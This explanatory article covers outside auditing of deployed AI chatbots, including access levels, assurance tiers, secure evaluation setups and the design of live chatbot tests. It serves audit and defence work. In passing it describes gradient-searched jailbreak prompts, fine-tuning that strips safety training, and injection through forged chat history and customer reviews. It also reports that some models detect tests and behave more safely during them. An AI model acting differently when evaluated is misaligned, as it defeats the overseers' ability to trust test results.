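# Third-party auditing of deployed AI systems: access, consent, and testing bots the tester does not control

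## Who is involved when an outsider tests a deployed AI system

In third-party auditing, someone who neither built nor runs an AI system tests or inspects it. Auditors can be university researchers, journalists, consultancies, non-profits or public authorities. Audits are harder to arrange once a system is in use, because it then has customers, its owners keep changing it, and it often depends on software from several companies. An outsider who types a test question into a shop's chat window may be using the services of four firms, only one of which is named on the page.

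### Models, systems and the companies behind them

A model is the trained component, such as a large language model, which takes in text and generates a reply. A deployed system is that model together with the instructions, data, tools, filters and interface through which people use it. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) drew nearly the same line in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, after reviewing the academic literature and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They define a model as trained parameters and an architecture, and a system as a model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The distinction was less settled than one might expect, as they counted 83 definitions of systems and related terms and 43 of models. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, treats models as essential components of AI systems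 but not as systems on their own.

Courts and regulators have had to decide whether a fault lies in an application or in the model underneath it. Sun and colleagues describe the AlienChat case in China, in which a court convicted the developers of a chat application for producing obscene material. The court attributed the fault to the application because it found that the application's components had drawn the obscene output out of the model. Someone who had tested only the model could easily have missed the cause. Someone who looks only at the application can likewise miss a fault in the model. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data that OpenAI had used to train the model, and the service came back after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that the data may still have been embedded in the model, where a change to the service would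 not affect it.

Two kinds of company stand behind most chatbots. The developer trains the model. The operator puts a bot into use, often on a model that another company trained. A bot, in this sense, is any deployed chatbot or AI agent that answers or acts for people outside the operator's organisation. (An agent carries out tasks as well as talking. It will typically count as an AI system under EU law, according to the European Commission, because it usually has some form of interface.)

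In the AI Act, the word "operator" covers more than businesses that run bots. The Act's definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, apply it to providers, deployers, importers, distributors and others. The Act's closest term for a business that runs a bot is "deployer", which means anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority in a professional setting. But a business that has an AI system developed for it and puts it into service under its own name fits the Act's definition of a "provider".

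### A shop, a plugin and a model

Suppose an online shop wants a chatbot to answer questions about deliveries and returns. The shop has no machine-learning staff, so it installs a plugin, a ready-made website add-on that connects customers to a commercial language model. This arrangement is common. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) studied 17 such plugins on more than 10,000 public websites.

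They found that the plugins connect to the model in two ways. With the first type, mostly made for the website software WordPress, a customer's message goes from the browser to the shop's own web server and from there straight to the company that supplies the model. The shop pays that company directly, through an access key tied to its account. With the second type, the message goes to the plugin vendor's servers, the vendor passes it on to the model, and the shop pays the vendor a subscription. The customer sees the same chat window in both cases, but the two types differ in which companies handle the messages and which have reason to object if an outsider sends ten thousand of them.

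| Party | What it controls | How a test can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| The shop (operator) | The bot's instructions, product information and tools, such as order lookup | It may pay for the test messages, and its staff may chase fake orders or complaints |
| The plugin vendor | The code that carries the conversation and, with the second type, the servers too | Test traffic runs through its software and may expose flaws that all its clients share |
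| The model developer | The model, and the terms on which others may use it | It receives hostile prompts that appear to come from a paying client |
| The hosting company | The machines on which the shop's website runs | It sees a burst of automated traffic that can look like an attack |
| The customers | Their own messages, orders and reviews | They may lose service, or a tester may come across their personal data |

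A flaw in the shop's chatbot may be one that only the plugin's vendor can fix. Eight of the 17 plugins stored the conversation history in the visitor's browser and sent it back with each request, without checking whether anybody had altered it. A visitor could therefore forge earlier messages, including false instructions that seemed to come from the site's owner. The shop can't prevent this by changing its settings, so the vendor has to rewrite the plugin.

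Customers can also be involved, because the reviews they post can become part of a bot's input. Fifteen plugins offered tools, such as one that reads the website's pages to inform the bot's answers, that did not separate the shop's own text from text strangers had posted. About 13% of the e-commerce sites that Kaya and colleagues checked by hand had already exposed their bots to outside material such as product reviews.

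### Audits, red-teaming and benchmark scores

An audit assesses a system or organisation against stated criteria and ends in a reported conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it more fully as a systematic, evidence-based examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, carried out by a qualified party to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. The paper distinguishes two activities that an audit can combine. Evaluation measures properties, such as how often the shop's bot misstates the deadline for returns. Verification confirms a particular claim, such as a vendor's promise that it deletes conversations after thirty days.

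An audit's verdict depends heavily on its criteria, as the dispute over COMPAS shows. American courts have used this tool to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica compared false positives, meaning people whom the tool wrongly marked as high-risk, and argued that these errors fell more heavily on Black defendants. The tool's developer answered that its scores were calibrated, meaning roughly that a given score implied the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. More testing would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides were using different definitions of fairness. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) explain in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that analysts can reach conflicting verdicts from the same data when nobody has specified which kind of fairness the system must meet.

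Red-teaming is narrower. A red team tries to make a system fail or misbehave, for example by talking the shop's bot into promising a 90% discount. One success shows that the failure is possible, but not how often ordinary customers would run into it. A red team that finds no failures has not certified that the bot has none.

A benchmark score is narrower still, because it records how a model did on a fixed set of questions or tasks. The model behind the shop's bot may have an excellent score while the bot quotes last year's returns policy, because the policy comes from the shop's web pages, which the benchmark didn't cover. Vadlamani and colleagues point out more generally that developers embed models in larger pipelines, users find new uses after launch, and the incoming data drifts away from what the developer tested on. They add that companies can engineer good results on a known test,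 and cite Volkswagen's emissions scandal as a precedent.

### From housing tests to AI audits

Auditing from outside is older than the web. In the 1970s economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development designed "audit studies" to detect racial discrimination by landlords. Later researchers sent employers equivalent résumés under names such as "Emily" and "Lakisha" and compared the replies. The employers did not know they were taking part, and the method would fail if they did.

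By the 2010s researchers were asking similar questions about software. Latanya Sweeney found in 2013 that Google's ads were 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record for Black-sounding names than for white-sounding ones, according to course slides from Penn HCI. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed audits of online platforms as a research programme and sketched five designs: reading the platform's code, surveying its users, sending it automated queries ("scraping"), running programs that pose as users ("sock puppets"), and recruiting real people as testers.

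They also noticed that moving audits online changed who was under examination. A housing audit estimated how common discrimination was across many landlords and drew no conclusion about any one of them, whereas an audit of web search is, in most countries, an audit of Google. They therefore expected organised corporate opposition, and thought it would be strongest from companies that had done something wrong. A survey of chatbots on ten thousand small shops' websites is more like a housing audit than an investigation of Google, but the plugin vendors and model developers behind those chatbots are few enough to name individually.

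By 2021 the field was large enough for a systematic literature review, *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), and a book-length treatment, *Auditing Algorithms* (2021), by Metaxa, Park, Sandvig and colleagues. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2021), a British research body, reviewed the methods of academics, industry and civil society to see which ones regulators could use to inspect platforms.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep access to non-public information, and they reserve the phrase "frontier AI auditing" for work on the most capable systems that has such access. They give several reasons why a developer's own testing falls short. Staff can talk themselves out of their doubts. A company racing to launch has a motive to narrow its safety team's questions or hurry the sign-off. An auditor with several clients can also compare their practices, which nobody inside one company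 can do. Some evidence supports the case for outside testing. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have found safety problems in models before release, and the developers then addressed them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, from September 2026, adds that outsiders bring specialised knowledge, for example in biology.

That case is about developers, and Brundage and colleagues say they do not discuss audits of companies that only deploy other people's systems. They focus on developers because fixing a model improves every product that uses it. They also argue that an audit of a downstream company would be fully credible only if somebody had audited the underlying model. But even a clean audit of the developer does not cover the instructions that a shop wrote for its own bot, and Brundage and colleagues accept that assessments of particular deployments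 have to fill that gap.

At the shop's end, an outsider's contribution may also be much more basic than a fresh perspective. When Kaya and colleagues spot-checked websites in September 2024, they found 162 visible chatbots, of which 37 did not work. Thirteen of those had run out of their paid quota with the model supplier. It seems unlikely that owners who had not noticed a dead chatbot were testing it for subtler faults. (The same figure is a warning to testers, who could use up a small shop's quota themselves.)

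### Three ways in, and three questions to ask

The first way to get access to someone else's system is by agreement. The shop might hire a security firm to attack its bot, or a developer might let evaluators work inside the company, an arrangement NPR reports Anthropic has made with the consultancy Accenture. It is harder to say whether the shop can also agree on behalf of its vendor, its host and the model developer.

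Outsiders can also use legal power to get information about a system. Sandvig and colleagues describe SABRE, the flight reservation system that American Airlines owned and that travel agents used to book flights on many airlines. American arranged the results so that its own flights came up first, and its president told Congress that it had built the system for this purpose. In 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board responded with a rule that reservation systems must give anyone who asked the criteria they used to order flights and the weight of each, so nobody needed American's goodwill to get this information. Laws more often give such powers to a regulator than to the general public.

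The remaining route is to test without permission. A journalist at *The Atlantic* queried Netflix's web addresses repeatedly until he had a list of 76,897 film categories. According to Sandvig and colleagues, Netflix agreed or at least did not object. In a good deal of outside testing, it is similarly unclear whether the operator agreed or just didn't object. The technique does not reveal which route a tester took, because a hired tester, an inspector or a stranger could type the same question into the same chat window.

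Testers who want to cover many bots also have to find them. One of the two ways to do this is self-registration, in which an operator enrols its own bot for testing and proves that it controls the bot. The shop would come to the tester, show that it owns the website, and submit its chatbot for testing.

Automated discovery means finding bots by crawling, scanning or fingerprinting, without their operators' involvement. For example, Kaya and colleagues searched a public archive of web pages for the traces that each plugin leaves in a page's code, and found 10,417 sites.

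Audits differ in who permitted the test, what the tester could see, and what the tester may publish. Testers with more access tend to have less freedom to publish. Outside researchers usually have only the system's inputs and outputs, while a commissioned auditor may see documents or some of the model's internals. But developers who grant such access can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the result, according to Brundage and colleagues, and evaluators told NPR that no common standard governs what their reports include or leave out. For example, an outsider testing a shop's chatbot cannot read the instructions behind its replies and has signed no confidentiality agreement with the shop, though the website's terms of use may still bind them. An auditor hired by the shop can read those instructions but may need the shop's consent to publish anything about them.

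## What each level of access lets a tester establish

Software testers have long distinguished black-box, grey-box and white-box access by how much of a system's internals the tester can see. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) added outside-the-box access, meaning information about how people built and run the system. They argue that testers who can only send queries will miss too much, and most of their reasons concern what testers can do with the other kinds of access.

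### Black-box access

A tester with black-box access can send inputs to the system and read the outputs, as any customer can. The tester can run a fixed set of questions, write hostile prompts by hand, or have a program generate thousands of prompts and refine the ones that come closest to working.

To estimate how often the bot fails, the tester needs questions that resemble those of real customers. Suppose the tester draws 300 such questions about returns at random and the bot answers all of them correctly. If the bot's true error rate were 1% or more, the chance of this result would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The tester can therefore be fairly confident that the bot gets fewer than 1% of such questions wrong.

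The result gives no evidence about how the bot handles other kinds of question, and very little about rare triggers, such as an odd phrase that makes the bot reveal someone else's order. Testers can't try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues report that black-box methods have been unreliable at finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) and backdoors (hidden triggers that somebody has planted in a model).

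The tester also can't tell what caused a failure. If the bot won't discuss a faulty kettle, the model may have refused, the shop's instructions may have forbidden the subject, or a separate filter may have blocked the reply. Asking the bot why doesn't help much, because language models' explanations of their answers often don't match the process that produced those answers.

### Grey-box access

Grey-box access gives a tester a partial view of the model's internals. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then choosing one. A grey-box tester may see these probabilities as well as the chosen token. If a bot correctly answers "30 days" but gave "14" a probability of 40%, a black-box tester who asked only once would see the correct answer and miss the risk of a wrong one. The probabilities also help an attacker, who can change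 a prompt word by word and keep each change that makes a forbidden reply more likely, even before that reply appears.

For a deployed bot, the useful internals are often more ordinary, such as the shop's instructions and the passages the bot looked up before answering. With these, a tester can find out whether the bot retrieved last year's returns policy or retrieved the right one and misread it. If it misread the right policy, the tester can't tell why from these records.

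### White-box access

With white-box access, a tester can read the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusted) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes while processing a text), and can fine-tune it (train it further on new examples). Casper and colleagues devote three of their four main arguments to white-box access.

White-box attacks can be stronger because the tester can compute gradients, which measure how much a small change in each part of the input would affect the output. The tester can then calculate which change to make. This works very well on image systems. Text is harder because one word can't be changed gradually into another, so testers use the gradient to guide a search through possible substitutions. The prompts they find often look like gibberish that a human red team would be unlikely to type.

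The advantage of white-box access is less clear for chatbots. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box methods are competitive against language models, and that prompts written by people are among the most effective attacks. They also report that several of the best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from white-box work on a different model whose weights anyone could download. An outsider could try this method on the shop's bot without being granted white-box access.

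Casper and colleagues' second argument is that white-box access lets a tester look for what a model represents internally. Suppose an auditor worries that a model panders to users' politics. A black-box tester can only look for pandering in conversations, but a white-box tester can train a classifier to guess from the model's activations whether a user has said they are conservative or liberal. If the classifier can't tell, the tester has better evidence that the model won't adapt its answers to the user's politics than conversations alone could provide. This isn't proof, because a better classifier might succeed. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect and that analyzing large models thoroughly remains an open problem.

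The third argument, about fine-tuning, seems the strongest. Researchers have found that further training on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo a language model's safety training. A tester who fine-tunes a model can discover abilities that its developer suppressed but did not remove. Those abilities matter if someone steals the weights, or if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service.

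The shop can't give a tester access to the weights when its bot runs on a commercial model, because only the developer has them. Even with that access, a tester couldn't learn from the weights what the developer knew about a fault or how the shop handled complaints.

### Outside-the-box access

Casper and colleagues argue that access to a company's documents, data, source code and people helps auditors aim their tests. An auditor who has read the company's own test results can concentrate on what the company didn't test. An auditor who learns that an unrepresentative group of people supplied the training examples knows which biases to look for. Access to training data can also reveal faults directly, as when researchers found overlooked hateful and child-abuse material in widely used datasets.

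*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes a case where knowledge of the training would have helped an auditor. Around 2017, Facebook's news feed ranked posts by a formula that gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. The public learned of this from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen the formula earlier could have asked the company to justify it.

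Documents describe how a system is meant to work. Cen and Alur point out that the same training data or training procedure can produce models that behave quite differently. An auditor who has read all of a system's documentation but never queried it therefore doesn't know how it behaves.

| Access to the shop's chatbot | What the tester receives | A question the tester can answer | What stays hidden | Who can grant it |
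|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Replies in the chat window | How often does the bot misstate the returns deadline? | Whether the model, the instructions or a filter caused the error | Already open to any customer, though permission to test is another matter |
| Grey-box | The bot's instructions, the passages it looked up, perhaps token probabilities | Did the bot look up an old policy or misread the current one? | Why the model misread it | The shop or plugin vendor; the developer for probabilities |
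| White-box | The model's weights and activations, and the ability to fine-tune it | Can a computed string of text make the model ignore the shop's instructions? | What the companies knew and decided | The developer, unless the weights are public |
| Outside-the-box | Chat logs, complaints, plugin code, training records, interviews | How many customers got the wrong deadline, and did the shop know? | Whether the bot now behaves as the documents describe | Each company, for its own records |

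### Whether black-box access is enough

Cen and Alur conclude that auditors should have black-box access as a minimum. They compare it to crash-testing a car, where access to the weights would also let the tester inspect every component. Both kinds of access let the auditor examine the system itself, which reading about how it was built can't replace. A black-box audit doesn't require a company to disclose trade secrets, and the tester can pose situations that haven't arisen yet. It can also be standardised, because the same questions work on systems with different internals. For example, a tester could ask thousands of shops' bots about returns, whichever model each one uses.

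Cen and Alur go too far when they write that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how an AI system would behave in practice. They are contrasting software with human recruiters, who can change their behaviour when an auditor is watching. But Casper and colleagues note that a developer who knows the test can adjust the model's answers to it, and Cen and Alur themselves list manipulation among the unsolved problems. The contrast has also weakened since 2024. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, warns that some models can tell a test from real use and may behave more safely during the test. It concludes that evaluators need white-box access. Apollo would benefit from that conclusion, but its concern is reasonable.

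Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test to decide how much further access it needs. They represent the system as *f* and the requirement as a function *g*, and the system complies when *g*(*f*) ≤ 0. If the shop's bot may get at most 1% of returns questions wrong, *g*(*f*) is its error rate minus 0.01. The auditor can presume that the bot complies and look for evidence that it doesn't, or presume the opposite and look for evidence that it does.

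If the auditor presumes compliance, the shop passes once its bot answers, say, 20 out of 20 questions correctly. But a bot that is wrong 5% of the time has about a 36% chance of doing that. The shop also has no reason to supply more evidence, since more evidence can only hurt it. If the auditor presumes failure, the shop needs about 300 correct answers, as above, to pass, so it has a strong reason to help the tester get them.

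New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of hiring software. The city's rules call for enough data to be "statistically significant" but don't specify whether auditors should start by presuming that an employer complies. Cen and Alur argue that if auditors presume compliance, employers do best by releasing as little data as possible. The requirement may also be impossible to meet, because a significance test can reject its starting presumption but can't confirm it.

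The two papers are mostly compatible. Casper and colleagues say that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, and Cen and Alur say that it is necessary. Cen and Alur add that it can't reveal a developer's intentions or show whether the developer followed good practice, and they cite Casper and colleagues on how deeper access helps people *fix* faults. The papers disagree about how much access should be the default. Cen and Alur think access to the full development process is often unnecessary, partly because an audit meant for many systems can't be tailored to each one. Casper and colleagues want deeper access wherever people want more scrutiny, and they expect developers to resist unless the law requires it.

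Cen and Alur's minimum level of access looks adequate for testing a claim about how often the shop's bot gets the deadline wrong. A few thousand refusals are weak evidence for a developer's claim that nobody can make its model help with an attack, and to test that claim, the tester needs the tools that Casper and colleagues describe.

### What outsiders get, and how far to trust the result

Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators of leading models had only the access that ordinary users have. A few collaborations, mainly with government institutes, also included internal documents or a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), evaluators also often have little time, and the EU's code of practice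 for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. OpenAI has since agreed to admit four outside assessors, though Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that their access is limited.

The trustworthiness of an audit depends on more than access. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of developers, which also take into account how much time the auditor has and how much the auditor must rely on the company's own statements.

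| Level | Time and access | Confidence claimed | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, with token probabilities and safety filters that the auditor can switch off; some documents and interviews | No glaring faults in one system, relying heavily on the company's statements | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company conceals |
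| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access to the main systems, incident and decision records, wider interviews | Conclusions that rest mainly on the auditor's own evidence, including repeats of the company's tests | Faults in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, training data, constant monitoring, authority to examine any decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting would come to light | Deception that compromises the monitoring or the hardware supply chain |
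| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Conclusions hold even if the company tries hard to deceive | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

A high level means the auditor can be very confident in a conclusion, even if the conclusion is that a company's safeguards are poor. At AAL-2 the auditor must also check that the model under test is the one the public uses, for instance by comparing the two models' statistical signatures. Without that check, even a careful audit may not describe the deployed product.

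Only AAL-1 had any precedent when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026. They thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 possibly during 2027 if investment began soon. Their rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 and AAL-4. A developer might pay that much, but the shop won't.

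The names of the levels can also mislead. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as black-box access, although it includes token probabilities, which Casper and colleagues count as grey-box. A list of what the tester could do is more informative than either label.

### Deep access without handing over the model

Developers' main objection to deeper access is that their models might leak. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) use this case, among others, to map the risks in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They wrote the paper for a taskforce at RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, with support from Google and advice from 39 experts.

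One comparison of kinds of access with kinds of harm rates each combination as low, medium or high risk. The ratings are indicative judgements, not measurements. The riskiest form of access in this comparison is the ability to change a model's internals, which an intruder could use to remove safety controls or plant a backdoor. Fine-tuning tests need this ability. Plain queries also carry some risk, because someone who collects enough answers can use them to train an imitation of the model.

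The taskforce recommends several ways to let testers work on a model without taking a copy away:

- **Scoped interfaces.** The developer builds an API (a connection through which programs send requests) that offers only the functions a particular evaluation needs. The weights stay on the developer's servers.
- **Secure enclaves.** A protected part of the hardware runs the test and keeps the model and data out of reach of people outside it.
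- **No-export environments.** Testers work inside a controlled system from which they can't copy the model or its data.
- **Expiring credentials.** Logins stop working automatically when the evaluation ends, so a forgotten or stolen account doesn't become a way back in.

Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, which lets the tester run any analysis on the model but not copy its parameters. In one proposal, the tester writes a test using full access to a mock model and mock data, then submits it to run on the real model and data. For closer work, they suggest rooms on the developer's premises and point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites in person.

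These arrangements cost money and reduce flexibility. Interfaces are hard to design because some harmless-looking outputs can let a tester reconstruct the weights. On-site work requires auditors to travel and follow the host's rules. Enclaves are still at an early stage. Brundage and colleagues describe trials involving Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in production.

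Hurel and colleagues recommend logging and reviewing evaluators' sessions and checking their queries for suspicious patterns. This is a sensible defence against theft, but it may also show the developer the test questions, which it could then train on. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that a secure arrangement has to protect the evaluator's unpublished tests as well as the developer's model. Brundage and colleagues likewise want environments in which the company can't watch or influence the tests. It isn't obvious how to reconcile this privacy with close monitoring for theft, although an independent party could perhaps hold the logs.

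The shop needs a much simpler setup. It could give an auditor a temporary read-only login to the bot's settings and a set of chat logs without customers' names.

### From access to evidence

After leading AI companies promised outside evaluators access to their operations, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raised the question of how to make the results useful. At every level, access lets a tester gather evidence, but the findings support a conclusion only if the test is relevant to that conclusion.

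Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* suggests checking what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence there is that the test supports the claim. Suppose the plugin vendor claims that the shop's bot never reveals one customer's order to another. An auditor who spends a month with the model's weights and runs a standard benchmark gets no evidence about this. A tester with only the chat window can get some by opening two accounts and trying to get the first account's order while logged in to the second, though that evidence covers only the methods they tried. Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the specific settings of a test.

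Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes audits in which evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims. It warns that access may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks evaluators to disclose their methods and the nature of their access along with their findings. Casper and colleagues had asked for the same disclosure in 2024. Readers need this information to interpret the findings, because an auditor's failure to find a backdoor is weak evidence that none exists if the auditor could only type questions.

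## How a live chatbot is tested through its public interface

An outside tester who has only the chat window needs to plan carefully, because nobody will supply the bot's settings or explain an odd reply. The tester chooses a target and a way to reach it, opens accounts, keeps the settings they control constant, writes prompts and sends each one, usually several times. The tester then extracts the answers from the replies, grades them, checks the grading and works out how much the result proves. A mistake at any stage can look like a fault in the bot.

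### Choosing the target and opening accounts

Testers can often reach the same model through more than one route, or access surface. Anyone testing ChatGPT can type into the website, as the public does, or write a program that sends prompts through OpenAI's API. The API is quicker, and much of the published evidence about chatbots comes from it. A small shop's bot usually has only a chat window.

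Some chatbot features are available only through the public interface. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) studied what ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika remember about their users. The companies' APIs don't include long-term memory, so the researchers opened accounts on the websites and played two invented people, each with about 83 personal details, such as an illness or a family quarrel. They chose unusual details, so if a bot later repeated one, it had probably stored it rather than guessed it.

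Testers mentioned invented personal details while making ordinary requests, such as asking for help with an email, and asked the bots about those details in later conversations. Then they deleted the chat history and saved memories, waited 48 hours and asked again. All five bots still disclosed some details, on average in about 2% of replies for Claude and 18% for ChatGPT. The accounts were synthetic, so the test didn't expose anyone's real medical history. But a bot could guess a common trait such as heavy drinking rather than remember it. To measure how often that happens, a tester would need a comparison account that had never mentioned drinking.

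In the audit by Jarin and colleagues, a program did most of the typing by controlling an ordinary web browser. A person first logged in, solved the CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to keep programs out) and completed two-factor authentication. Replika accepted text only when the program typed it one character at a time. Collecting about 3,800 conversations took some 400 hours over June and July 2026. The team dropped xAI's Grok because its defences against bots made automation unreliable, and Mistral's chatbot because a free account allowed only about 25 messages a day. A company can therefore escape this kind of audit by blocking automated traffic, which its terms of service may already forbid.

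The tester also has to decide which settings to change. Testing what customers experience means keeping the default settings, while comparing two systems requires switching off anything that might differ between them. For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) turned off memory and chat history and disabled tools such as web search. They couldn't disable web search in Gemini, so they began every Gemini prompt by asking it not to search. These changes make a comparison cleaner but make the bot less like the one most people use.

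### Writing the prompts

Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, tested whether Amazon's shopping chatbot, Rufus, works equally well for people who write in different English dialects. They think the best prompts come from real users, but collecting those is slow and expensive. They instead used questions that Amazon had suggested or said customers had asked, such as whether a particular coffee maker is easy to clean.

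A rule-based program rewrote each question in five dialects, including African American, Indian and Singaporean English. The researchers also made versions in lower case, without punctuation and with typos, for a total of 720 prompts. They could not query Amazon's chatbot, Rufus, by program, so they entered the prompts by hand in Amazon's mobile app, using a new account and clearing the history after each prompt.

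Two prompts make a fair comparison only if they differ in a single respect. Harvey and colleagues examined an existing collection of tweets in African American English, paired with translations into standard American English. The translators had also tidied the punctuation and often removed swear words, so a model that responded badly to the originals might have been reacting to the swearing rather than the dialect. The rewriting program avoids this problem, but it left some questions unchanged. The results also show how Rufus responds to a certain kind of text, which may differ from how it responds to people who speak the dialect.

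The audit still found a specific fault that Amazon could fix. When a question about a product included the verb "to be", as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus answered 6 of 108 prompts (6%) wrongly. Speakers of African American and Singaporean English often leave that verb out. When the verb was missing, as in "This jacket machine washable?", Rufus responded to 25 of 36 prompts (69%) by searching for other products instead of answering.

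### Repeating prompts and grading replies

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a bot can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Harvey and colleagues found that Rufus gave the same reply each time, and they didn't repeat their prompts. Wang and colleagues sent every prompt five times and measured test-retest agreement, the probability that two attempts at the same question are both right or both wrong. If a bot answers correctly in four of five attempts, six of the ten possible pairs agree, so its agreement on that question is 60%.

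A program that grades a chatbot's replies must first find the answer in each one. A shop's bot might say, "Returns are easy! You have 30 days, though sale items have 14", and the program must identify the number that answers the question. Wang and colleagues used pattern-matching rules and a small language model to extract a letter or number from each reply.

The tester also needs a rule for scoring refusals. In their test of factual knowledge, Wang and colleagues left out questions that the bot declined to answer, so a bot that avoided hard questions could score better than one that tried them. Harvey and colleagues counted unsure and incorrect replies separately. Separate counts suit a shop's chatbot better, because a customer who gets no answer about a refund has still had poor service.

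Automated graders make mistakes, so people have to check their marks. One member of Wang's team reviewed 1,280 replies and agreed with the program on 98.7% of them. Most were replies that the program had marked wrong or couldn't read, so this check would have missed many wrong answers that the program had marked right. In the study by Jarin and colleagues, two people independently labelled 500 replies drawn evenly from all the bots. The better of two grading models matched the agreed labels 99% of the time, and the cheaper one matched them 94% of the time.

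Even 99% accuracy may be too low for a grader when failures are rare. Suppose a shop's bot reveals another customer's order once in every 1,000 replies. A sample of 3,000 replies will contain about three real failures, but a grader that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies will add about 30 false alarms. Somebody has to read everything the grader flags, as well as a random sample of what it passes.

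### Whether an API score describes the product

Wang and colleagues tested whether API scores are a good guide to the product people use. Between 6 March and 24 May 2026, they sent identical prompts through the API and the public interface to seven systems: two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini. Of the nine benchmarks they used, six covered general abilities such as school mathematics and common sense, and the other three covered social bias, factual knowledge and sycophancy. The sycophancy test presents a quarrel twice, once as told by the person in the right and once by the person in the wrong, and counts how often the model sides with whoever is telling the story.

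Websites are slow to test, so the researchers used a shortened version of the six general benchmarks, with 858 questions instead of 28,659. Adding the other three benchmarks and running five trials still brought the total to about 7,290 prompts per system on each surface. For each prompt, their program waited until every session was ready, then submitted it to all of them within seconds. This kept updates between requests from distorting the comparison.

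| Possible distortion | What Wang and colleagues did | What could still distort the result |
|---|---|---|
| The company sends some accounts to a different version | Used one network and one subscription tier per company; compared accounts on one benchmark and found no significant differences | Hidden experiments on particular users |
| The bot adapts to its user | Turned off memory and history; started each trial with a new browser profile | Signals such as the browser's technical fingerprint |
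| The website uses extra tools | Disabled them, or asked Gemini not to search | Searches that Gemini ran anyway |
| The system changes during the test | Submitted prompts to both surfaces within seconds | Different versions running permanently on the two surfaces |
| Web pages format replies differently | Reduced all replies to plain text and used the same grader | Filters that changed a reply before it reached the page |

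Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than through the websites, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.2 to 5.6 points. All seven systems were less accurate on average through their websites, by 1.9 to 4.6 points. Test-retest agreement was 96.9% through the API and 94.8% through the websites.

Individual results varied widely around these averages. On the sycophancy test, where a higher score is better, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 73% through the API and 44% through the website. On the social bias test, GPT 5.3 Instant did slightly better through the website than through the API. The ranking of the systems could also change. On a test of working out what a sentence refers to, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Haiku by five points through the API, but Haiku was slightly ahead on the website.

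Wang and colleagues also say that switching from the API to the website can lower performance as much as going back a full model version. This is a bit misleading, because they compared GPT 5.3 Instant with GPT 5.4 running without its reasoning mode, and the newer model scored lower on eight of the nine benchmarks. The comparison shows that the gap between the API and the website can be as large as the gap between two versions, but it doesn't show how much an upgrade improves performance.

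The researchers then tried to make the API behave like the websites. Companies add hidden instructions to website conversations, and copies of these circulate online. When the researchers added the copies to API prompts for five systems, test-retest agreement fell almost to the websites' level, but the accuracy gap didn't close. In one case the gap grew much wider, with GPT 5.3 Instant's API score on a common-sense test falling from 88% to 63%, compared with 91% on the website. The circulating instructions may have been incomplete or out of date.

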